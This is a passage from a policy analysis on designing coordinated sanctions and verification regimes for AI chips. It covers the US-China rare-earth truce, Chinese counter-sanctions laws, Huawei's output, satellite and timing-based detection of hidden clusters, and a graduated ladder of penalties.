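FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has never put it on either list, including in February 2026 (Мінфін's *FATF додала Кувейт та Папуа — Нову Гвінею до «сірого» списку* (2026)). FATF's members decide on listings by consensus, so a country with allies among them is hard to list. A chip club that also decided by consensus could easily list Laos but might never list a country that the United States needed as an ally.

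### Do AI chips meet the conditions?

One condition for trade restrictions to work is that outsiders can't get the restricted good elsewhere. AI chips mostly meet this condition for countries other than China. Huawei's share of the market is still small, and smugglers or foreign data centres can replace some of what a country loses but would struggle to supply a national AI industry. The club also needs only a few countries to start, because the number depends on who makes the chips, not on who buys them.

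A second supplier would change this quickly. Suppose that a country would gain $10 billion a year from the club's chips and that following the rules would cost it $3 billion:

| | No second supplier | Second supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the club's chips | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Value of what it can get outside | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Gain from access to the club | $8 billion | $2 billion |
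| Cost of following the rules | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Does it join? | Yes | No |

Outsiders might stay out even if the second supplier's chips were worse than the club's, as long as the difference mattered less to them than the burdens of membership. The ban would also cost members more, since each sale they refused might give a competitor a permanent customer. The club could respond by relaxing its rules, offering money or admitting the second supplier.

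**Clear criteria.** Chip controls don't currently meet this condition. The United States threatens countries that tolerate evasion but hasn't published a test for what counts as tolerating it. By comparison, a finance ministry can read FATF's criteria and work out how close its country is to a review. The uncertainty would do more harm if a second supplier appeared, because a government planning a data centre might prefer somewhat slower chips that it was sure to receive.

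A country can improve its chances of getting licences by helping American enforcement, but there is no agreed plan whose completion would end the restrictions. Restoring access may also not fully restore trade. Lagarda and Verastegui find that only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the grey list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships. A country that had equipped its data centres with another supplier's chips and software might also be slow to switch back, so a club that faced a rival supplier would have to suspend countries sparingly.

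**Help with compliance.** No fund pays for customs officers or data-centre inspectors in countries that chips pass through. Belfield's proposed agency would monitor compliance, but it would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give poorer countries another reason to join. A fund would be cheap compared with the chips. A million H100s would have cost $34 billion at their release price. One percent of that is $340 million, more than the enforcement budget the Bureau of Industry and Security requested for 2027. In the example above, the country with a second supplier would still join if the club gave it more than $1 billion a year. The Montreal Protocol's members did much the same for China and India, which could also have managed without the members' supplies.

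## Can sanctions work against a state that can retaliate?

Most countries that lost access to a club's chips could do little to retaliate against its members, but China could do a lot. It makes 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. China has already restricted exports of these materials in response to American chip controls, and in 2025 the United States suspended one of its rules as part of a deal to resume them.

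### The affiliates rule and the rare-earth truce

The Entity List names particular companies, so a listed company could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. At the end of September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with the "affiliates rule", which automatically restricted any company in which listed companies together owned at least 50%, directly or indirectly (Federal Register, 2025). If two listed firms owned 30% and 25% of a server maker, the server maker would face the same restrictions, even if nobody had accused it of anything.

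The next month, China announced its broadest rare-earth controls yet. They covered five more elements, some processing technology, and foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The United States similarly claims control over chips made abroad. In South Korea on 30 October, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce.

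| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026 | Suspends the October rare-earth controls for a year, and a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026 |
| 24 September 2026 | Announces that both sides will extend the truce to 10 January 2027 | |
| 5–9 November 2026 | Extends the suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January | Extends the suspension of the rare-earth controls to 10 January |
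| 16–19 November 2026 | Announces the remote-access rule, which takes effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit | Threatens countermeasures, then hosts the summit |
| 24 November 2026 | | Extends the suspension of the gallium ban to 27 January |

The notice that suspended the affiliates rule set it to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but the Bureau extended the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the Bureau gave no substantive reason for the extension, but that it fits the terms of the truce. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, the two leaders promised to draw up a plan for "strategic stability". CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account of the meeting mentioned AI chips.

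This is good evidence that China can make the United States give up a new control, at least temporarily. But as part of the truce, the United States also shelved an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), so nobody can say how much leverage the rare earths alone gave China. The United States also gave up fairly little, since the companies already on the Entity List stayed there and the main chip controls remained in force.

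A year later the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, a step that probably matters more for Chinese AI than the affiliates rule does. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026), but by early December China had not reimposed its mineral controls.

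China may have held back for reasons largely unrelated to its strength. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Xi wants calm relations before a leadership congress in 2027, and that officials are waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces the new rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China keeps a "re-escalation switch". If China used it, it would probably lose the tariff relief it gained from the truce.

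China also never suspended some of its controls. Exporters have needed licences for seven other rare earths since April 2025, including two used in magnets for missiles and electric vehicles. Rare earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026).

### Laws against obeying foreign sanctions

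Since 2020 China has also built laws that punish companies for carrying out other countries' sanctions. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) traces them from a blacklist of "unreliable" foreign companies, through the blocking rules and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, to two decrees issued in April 2026.

Decree 835 is the more important of the two for chips. It allows the justice ministry to declare a foreign measure improper and order people not to follow it. The government can put violators on a "Malicious Entity List", fine them and freeze their assets. Chinese companies harmed by the measure can sue whoever carried it out, with official support, according to People's Daily Online's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

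Suppose a cloud company in Singapore ends a Chinese customer's contract to comply with the American remote-access rule. The customer could sue it in China. A company with no staff or property there might ignore the lawsuit, but Samsung and SK Hynix, which own memory factories in China, would have much more to lose.

China used these and related powers several times in 2026:

| Date | Chinese measure | What it responded to |
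|---|---|---|
| 2 May | First order under the 2021 blocking rules | US sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil |
| May and August | Orders under Decree 835 not to assist foreign investigators | EU investigations involving the security company Nuctech and the online retailer JD.com |
| 22 June | Restrictions on 56 US entities | Probably the Pentagon's listing of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as Chinese military companies |
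| 5 August | Ban on dealings with Compliance Testing, an American firm | The firm's help with US telecoms restrictions on China |

CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026) covers the Iranian case, and China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026) covers the EU cases. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) covers the June restrictions, and Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026) covers the August ban.

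None of these cases involved punishing a company for obeying chip controls. According to Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026), the US government warned American companies on 30 November 2026 that Decree 835 could expose them to such punishment, but the only uses of the decree it cited were the EU cases. China may be reluctant to punish companies that obey the controls because it still buys from them. If it seized ASML's assets, for instance, ASML might stop selling it the older machines that the rules allow.

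The laws may still affect a coalition's sanctions. A company unsure which government will punish it could comply quietly, ask for an exemption, or leave one of the two markets. Companies that leave China would have less to fear from its laws, so heavy use of Decree 835 could reduce China's influence over them.

### Can China replace the chips?

A target state can harm the sender by retaliating, and it can limit the harm to itself by finding substitutes for what it loses. China's main substitute for American chips is Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025 (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its newer 910C chips in 2026. The 910C has roughly three-quarters of the H100's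 speed, so 600,000 of them would amount to about 460,000 H100e, or about 60% of the capacity of the largest single AI data centre in May 2026.

Shortages of processors and memory limit Huawei's output. SMIC, which makes its processors, can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines. Fewer than half of the AI chips SMIC makes reportedly work, compared with about 90% at TSMC for the same generation of technology. Each Huawei 910C also needs 128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricts sales of this memory to China by the three companies that make most of the world's supply. If SMIC made twice as many processors, Huawei might not have enough memory for them.

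Some of Huawei's output also came from abroad. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped more than two million processor dies for the 910B to Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. TSMC says it followed the rules. If the estimate is right, some of Huawei's early production relied on unauthorised acquisition and is weaker evidence of what China can make by itself.

The Chinese government has sometimes discouraged companies from buying American chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Such discouragement gives Huawei guaranteed customers and weakens coercion, since a coalition can't threaten to withhold something the target has decided not to buy. But Chinese demand for Nvidia's best chips clearly remains. The Institute for Progress,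 a Washington think tank, estimates that China gets 24% of its AI computing power by renting capacity abroad and another 22% from smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

American officials and AI companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This can save a lot of computation because the developer doesn't have to repeat all the work that produced the stronger model. Collecting the answers requires only access to that model, which chip sanctions don't block. But distillation only partly substitutes for chips. The developer still needs them to train its own model and serve customers, and copying a model's answers is a poor way to overtake it.

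### Do controls help Huawei or hold China back?

Critics of the November rule argue that Chinese companies which can no longer rent Nvidia chips will buy chips from Huawei instead, giving it more revenue and more engineers to fix its unreliable software. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, disagrees. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, he argues that access to chips is an important reason American companies lead in AI and that the new rule will put Chinese companies under more strain.

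The early signs support Miller. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, abandoned a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia. Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, had not released a model planned for November, and the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Nvidia's distributors reportedly refuse to supply anyone who rents computing power to Chinese businesses, even below the rule's threshold.

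These effects cover only the first few weeks, so they don't show what will happen over several years. That depends largely on whether Huawei is short of customers or parts. If it already sells everything it can make, extra customers won't increase its output this year, though they may give it money and a reason to invest in making more. The shortages of memory and working chips suggest that parts limit its output more than demand does. China also began subsidising its chip industry well before the American controls of 2022, so Huawei would probably have become a competitor without them, though perhaps more slowly.

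The gap in quality between individual Western and Chinese chips has been narrowing. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the leading Western chip was more than ten times as fast as the leading Chinese one in 2018 and about three times as fast in 2025. They still expect China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade, because it can't make enough chips.

If rentals provide 24% of China's computing power, its other sources would have to grow by 32% to make up for losing them. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that rentals would provide nearly a third by the end of 2027. Replacing that share would require the other sources to grow by almost 50%.

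By cutting off Chinese companies that rent chips, the new rule also gives up much of the leverage the United States could have had over them. Miller mentions analysts who thought that renting could create such leverage if the companies came to depend on it. This seems plausible, since a data centre can cut off a customer within minutes, while nobody abroad can take back a chip that is already in China.

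### Third countries under pressure from both sides

Most other governments would prefer to deal with both the United States and China. In August 2026 Reuters described a draft US letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, the draft rules out belonging to both Pax Silica and China's rival AI framework. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when or in what form the State Department would send it.

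Kazakhstan prompted the letter by joining Pax Silica in June and then the Chinese framework. It has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, so the United States wants it as an alternative to Chinese suppliers. Expelling Kazakhstan would punish it for joining both, but might also push its minerals towards China.

China's foreign ministry repeated that the country opposes closed groups in AI when the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, VOA reported. But China's counter-sanctions laws also put third countries in a difficult position, because their companies can face penalties for obeying American rules.

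A demand to choose sides is most likely to work on countries that need American chips and sell little to China. Others may stay in the American group but enforce its rules half-heartedly, which would be harder to detect than an open refusal. A coalition could avoid part of this problem by asking countries only to take specific actions, such as inspecting data centres and stopping re-exports. Kazakhstan, for example, could do both and still attend the Chinese group's meetings.

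### When the sender relaxes its own rules

A sender's commercial interests can damage sanctions as much as the target's retaliation can. When the Commerce Department drew up conditions for selling H200s to China in early 2026, it shared them with Nvidia, which asked Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly Tencent and Baidu for comments and passed their position on to US officials. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports this from a congressional committee's summary of an Nvidia lawyer's testimony. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the Chinese companies' changes.

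The buyers here were helping to write the safeguards meant to constrain them, although governments often consult the companies they regulate, and buyers can point out conditions that won't work. Reuters also reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist.

Trump has since suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. He also put off tougher chip limits before the summit, according to US media reports cited by CNA, saying "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". Each decision may have been reasonable as diplomacy, but together they give allies reason to think that the United States may trade away a restriction they have also made sacrifices for. They also give China reason to think that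 waiting, or offering to buy aircraft and soybeans, may work better than changing its conduct.

### If the United States or China breaks an agreement

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit their training runs, and one of them cheated. Since either could veto Security Council action, each would have to rely mainly on its own ability to respond. China could restrict mineral exports again if the United States cheated, and the United States could withhold chips and chipmaking equipment if China did.

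The most direct response to a violation is reciprocity, in which the other side resumes what it gave up. If American inspectors found a hidden Chinese data centre, the United States would restart its own large training runs. The threat is believable because a country can carry it out without a vote or the cooperation of banks or allies. Doing so also harms that country less than a trade ban would, since it regains something it wanted.

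A simple model shows when it would be enough. Let R be the monthly value to a country of mutual restraint, P the value if both sides race, and T the value of cheating while the other side still complies. The country can cheat for k months before the other side finds out and both race from then on. Let δ, a number below 1, be the weight the government gives to each month relative to the one before. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

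R ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ, which is the same as δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the longest delay in detection that still deters cheating is:

| Value of cheating per month (T) | δᵏ must be at least | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 months |
| 10 | 0.78 | 2 months |
| 20 | 0.89 | 1 month |

The numbers are invented, but in general, the more a country expects to gain from a secret lead, the faster the other must be able to detect it. The model also assumes that the cheater loses its advantage once both sides race. If a single forbidden training run produced an AI model that gave its owner a lasting lead, resuming the race would come too late, and the other government might turn to sabotage instead.

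Reciprocity also ends the restraint the agreement was meant to secure. If both governments thought large training runs were dangerous, restarting them would punish the cheater by increasing the danger to everyone. Either side could avoid this by responding first with measures unrelated to the limits, such as restrictions on minerals or equipment. The truce works this way, since each side has suspended a measure it can bring back. But linking an AI agreement to trade would expose it to ordinary trade disputes. In late November 2026 the United States announced plans for 20% tariffs on Chinese goods and warned that they could double if trade talks collapsed, according to The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*.

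The threat is more useful when each side keeps its promises in small steps, because each always has something left to withhold. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told reporters that China had learned to keep its promises "step by step". This protects China if the United States changes course, but American officials could see it as a failure to deliver.

The two governments have barely begun to build the necessary trust or means of verification. In September they discussed an emergency system for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA reported in November that it was not yet working. Such a system would be much easier to agree on than inspections of each other's data centres.

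The United States and China could put pressure on a third country much more credibly than on each other. If they agreed that no other state should run undeclared frontier training, the United States and its allies could withhold Nvidia's chips while China withheld Huawei's, and the target would have no obvious third supplier. Neither power would veto the sanctions to protect itself, and neither would fall behind the other by enforcing them. Both would still have to avoid making exceptions for friendly states, and the pressure could fade if their relations worsened, much as Russia's support for the UN sanctions on North Korea faded during the war in Ukraine.

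## How could a coordinated sanctions regime for AI chips be designed?

A coalition that wanted to pressure other countries over AI chips would have to agree in advance on what counts as a breach, how to prove it and how to respond. Researchers have studied how to detect breaches in much more depth than how to respond to them. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the detection of a violation, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the "escalation ladder" among its open research questions. The coalition would therefore have to base most of its response on methods that governments have tried elsewhere.

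### What counts as a breach?

A failure to declare chips is much easier to prove than a forbidden training run. An inspector who finds 20,000 undeclared chips only has to count them, but would need the operator's records to establish what they computed. A coalition could therefore make non-declaration, false export papers and refusal of an inspection offences in themselves, and impose heavier penalties if there is also evidence of a forbidden run. However, a careless company would commit the same basic offence as a deliberate cheat, so the penalty for a first failure to declare should probably be mild.

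The definition also has to cover clusters split across several sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires registration above 16 H100e, but an evader could put thousands of chips in small sites below that limit and link them over the internet. The draft forbids this too, but an inspector who found one site would struggle to prove that it belonged to a network. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a second limit added by MIRI, the institute behind the draft, of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the evader's costs and require five times as many sites, based on a simulation that extrapolates from smaller experiments.

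Rules on rented computing power need continuing checks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that such rules involve managing how much computing power customers accumulate and use over time, whereas older controls only had to block particular shipments.

### How small a site can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100e. The main clue is the cooling equipment.

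| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | What it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual on such a small building | A few hundred to about 1,300 declared data centres, and some factories |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses |

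The 10 MW figure comes from a single open-source study. Its image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government can make detection much harder by hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten say hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out. Electricity records could help only if the local power company cooperates, and surveillance aircraft need permission to fly over.

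Better algorithms will make dangerous training even harder to detect, because it will need fewer chips. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100e today. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, about 11,000 will be enough in two years and 3,700 in three. Satellites would then miss many of the sites capable of training such a model. Inspectors couldn't visit every suspicious building, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

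Investigators could also use sales records to look for hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million untraced. That is enough for 50 clusters of 20,000 chips, but the number of hidden clusters is surely much lower, because many of these chips probably belong to small, law-abiding companies.

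*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers may be able to spread a training run over many sites. Tracking works well for new chips, but for existing ones a coalition would depend heavily on owners' declarations.

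### Checking where chips are

Many AI chips can prove their identity with a secret key, which makes it possible to check roughly where they are. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because network congestion may have caused the delay.

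This would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, put the cost at less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that fewer than 500 servers could cover the world with good accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald compare it with other checks that could be running within about a year:

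| Check | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to the data centre | High | Expensive, and operators can stage it |
| Timing of replies | High | Doesn't work until the chip is installed and online |
| Order to send a randomly chosen chip to a US embassy within 24 to 48 hours | High | Needs a register of chips and trained embassy staff |
| Live video tour | Medium | AI can generate false video |
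| Audit of what cloud companies rent to whom | Medium | Needs access to the provider's records |
| Tracing of export documents | Low | Traders can forge them |

Even in-person inspections can fail. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs.

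An evader could also defeat the timing check by extracting a chip's key and using it elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying chips by tiny differences in their hardware instead, but this has been tested only on a small scale. More simply, an evader could relay the signal over a fast private line. The cutoff has to allow for the slowest replies from compliant chips, and each extra millisecond it allows means a chip could be about 100 kilometres further away without being detected. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a 5G radio into the chip's package to make reply times more consistent. In simulation, this cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds and detected every attempt to relay the signal from 300 kilometres away.

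Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in a data centre in Singapore or one just across the strait in Johor.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is already a tool of this kind. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to use it (Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of Epoch AI's total, and Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence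 obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it can monitor chips of the H100's generation but can cryptographically confirm the identity only of newer ones. The software runs on the operator's own servers, so the operator could disable it, and for now it mainly helps honest companies prove that they are complying.

### How much proof is enough?

Remote evidence alone is too weak to justify a penalty. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 suspicious buildings contain undeclared clusters, and that a satellite method flags 90% of these and 5% of the others. It would flag nine buildings with clusters and about 50 without, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. These flags could justify a request to inspect all 59 buildings, but not sanctions against their owners.

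*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that the international body that checks compliance could respond to ambiguous evidence by asking for an explanation, investigating further, demanding closer monitoring, ordering a temporary pause or imposing a partial penalty. A pause seems particularly useful when the suspicion is serious, because it stops the possible harm and an innocent operator can resume work afterwards. A pause would still be expensive, so the coalition should probably compensate operators who turn out to be innocent.

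The people who establish the facts should not also decide the punishment. A technical panel could determine by majority vote whether chips were undeclared, and governments could then decide on the heavier penalties without the accused state taking part. Secret intelligence complicates this because a company can't answer evidence it isn't allowed to see. One solution is to let intelligence justify an inspection but base penalties only on what the inspectors find and on documents the accused can examine.

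It may also be unclear whether the operator, its customer or the host government is to blame. Baker and colleagues propose reporting requirements, because a cloud company or host government should usually notice a violation on its own premises or territory before an international body does. The coalition could spare a company or government that reports a violation promptly, and penalise one that should have noticed it but didn't report it.

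### A graduated ladder

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, argue that small-scale smuggling calls for a weaker response than an unauthorised training run. A ladder of penalties could put this into practice, with stronger proof for each more damaging measure:

| Step | Measure | Who bears it | Proof required | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
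| 1 | Warning and request for records | Operator | Credible suspicion | The records explain the evidence |
| 2 | Inspection, with a pause in large training runs | Operator and its customers | Two independent pieces of evidence | Inspectors finish |
| 3 | No new chips | Operator, its affiliates and any trader involved | Inspectors' findings, or refusal to admit them | The operator declares all its chips |
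| 4 | No repairs, spare parts or software support | Operator | Inspectors' findings, and failure to correct the problem | Inspectors have the chips under monitoring |
| 5 | Frozen assets and no bank finance | Companies and people who took part knowingly | Documents or testimony showing that they knew | They surrender the chips or agree to monitoring |
| 6 | No new chips for the entire country | Host state | Repeated refusal to act on findings | The state completes an agreed plan |

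The early steps target the operator because it needs continuing supplies and can't easily disappear. Prosecutors can meanwhile pursue any traders they can reach. The financial measures come late because they affect business unrelated to AI. Penalties on the host state come last because they harm local companies that did nothing wrong, but omitting them would let a government benefit from tolerating evasion.

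Suppliers are possible targets of sanctions, but they can also help the coalition. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). The coalition could impose the same duty on server makers and distributors, which are often closer to the final buyer.

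A ban on repairs has some precedent. Researchers at Fudan University note that US rules can penalise companies for servicing illegally exported chips. But governments hesitate to go this far. Eastland reports that an earlier version of the Match Act would have banned ASML and others from servicing restricted chipmaking machines in China, and that the current version allows it with US permission.

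### Licences that lapse

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose licences that lapse, which could disable chips in places that inspectors can't enter. In one design, a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to an Intel product that locks some processor features until the customer pays for them. In another design, the chip contains thousands of tiny locks that each need regular authorisation, so breaking one achieves little.

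Both designs are years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips able to count and limit their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If licences take as long and work starts in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Such licences must also tolerate mistakes. If one in 1,000 checks fails by mistake, a site with 20,000 compliant chips will have about 20 failures every time the coalition checks them all. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore propose giving each chip a short lease that resumes after the next successful check, and investigating only if at least nine of the last 1,000 checks fail. An earlier proposal would have erased the chip's key, which could permanently disable honest customers' chips.

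A licence that depends only on time applies equally to forbidden training runs and ordinary use. With weekly licences, 20,000 H100s at half their theoretical peak could reach 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the coalition could refuse renewal. Shorter licences would stop cheats sooner but also make every bank and hospital that uses AI more dependent on whoever issues the licences.

Because of this dependence, many governments would see lapsing licences as a foreign off-switch. A country that bought such chips would have to trust the issuer not to let the licences lapse during a dispute over fishing or tariffs, and might buy Huawei chips instead. Nvidia campaigns against "kill switches", and the Chip Security Act states that it does not require one, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

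Several governments could share control of the licences, but the voting rule would matter. Requiring unanimous approval to renew a licence would let any one government shut down another country's data centres, while requiring it to refuse a renewal would let a single friendly government protect a violator. A majority vote avoids both problems but may not satisfy the major powers, which are used to having a veto.

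A less threatening option is to have chips report what they do without locking them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an agreement in which states use special hardware to prove their compliance. If one state stops providing proof, the others respond by different means, probably including ending their own compliance. This wouldn't stop a cheating state's chips from working, but countries would be much more likely to accept it.

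### Keeping the coalition together

Coalition members need to restrict the same companies, or buyers will order from whichever country has the weakest rules. Most US allies would have to change their laws first. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025) finds that allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or of the American rule on foreign-made goods, though they can generally introduce some chip controls. Weak enforcement and unwillingness to act are also obstacles. A coalition could agree on a minimum list of restricted companies by majority vote, give members a fixed time to adopt it, and let each member add other names.

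**Ownership.** A 50% ownership threshold, as in the American affiliates rule, is fairly easy to apply, but a blacklisted developer could own 49% of a data-centre company and still choose its managers. A rule based on control would cover that company, but exporters and banks would have to understand shareholder agreements that they may never see. Britain is consulting industry and could revise its own ownership and control rules as a result, according to FinIntegrity. The coalition might do best to apply the 50% rule automatically and add companies to the blacklist by name where control is less obvious.

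To prevent backfilling, members could promise that when one of them cuts off a target, the others won't sell it more than they did in the year before the cutoff. The limit should be in H100-equivalents (H100e) or total processing performance (TPP), because a limit in dollars would allow more chips whenever prices fell. The promise wouldn't bind a supplier outside the regime, such as Huawei.

**Compensation.** The costs of sanctions fall very unevenly. According to Eastland, ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, while Nvidia has told investors not to expect any. A chipmaker that loses a customer during a shortage can usually find another, but a toolmaker has far fewer possible buyers. The UN Charter lets countries that suffer from UN sanctions against someone else consult the Security Council, but does not entitle them to money. A chip coalition could offer more, such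 as orders from other members' chip factories or priority access to new chips. Such help would probably be easier to defend to taxpayers than direct payments to a company as profitable as ASML.

**Monitoring and appeals.** The disputes over Iran and North Korea have shown why the coalition would need its own experts to investigate violations, with a permanent mandate and an appointment process that no single member can block. It would also need a way to correct mistakes. People on the UN's al-Qaida sanctions list can apply to an independent ombudsperson. If the ombudsperson recommends removing someone, the sanctions on that person end after 60 days unless the committee in charge unanimously decides to keep them or one of its members refers the case to the Security Council. A similar procedure for chips would make it harder for one government to keep a company on the list for commercial reasons.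 Listings could also expire after two years unless somebody presented new evidence.

### Penalties in years, training runs in days

Ordinary enforcement is far too slow to stop a training run. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) describes a chip-design software company that settled with the US government in July 2025 over exports it had made between 2015 and 2020. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow much faster enforcement, but an accused state could still take six days to admit inspectors. In that time, 20,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's limit.

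Automatic penalties would save time and prevent governments from excusing their friends. They work best when the trigger is a simple fact, such as a missed deadline or a refusal to admit inspectors. If the trigger were "trying to build a dangerous model", governments would instead argue about whether the description applied. Automatic rules also punish honest mistakes, and governments can suspend them, as the United States did with its affiliates rule.

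A system that combines automatic penalties with ones that need a vote seems better than one that relies on either alone. New chip deliveries to an operator could automatically stop if it refused an inspection and resume once it admitted the inspectors. Financial sanctions and measures against an entire country would require a vote. If members worried that friendly governments would protect a violator, they could copy snapback, so that these penalties would take effect unless members voted to prevent them.

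Even an instant embargo has little effect on chips that are already running. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips would lose 90 a year. If the rate were ten times as high, perhaps because of heavier use, almost 80% would still be working after five years. Shortages of network equipment or cooling parts might cause more trouble, but an operator can buy some of this equipment from ordinary suppliers.

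The coalition can affect installed chips only if someone cuts their power, seizes them, brings them under monitoring or lets their licences lapse. Where it can't force the owner to comply, it could offer an amnesty. An owner who declared a hidden cluster by a set date could keep it in a monitored facility and rent it out for permitted work. This would reward some people who broke the rules, but owners would have a strong reason to accept because the chips are worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

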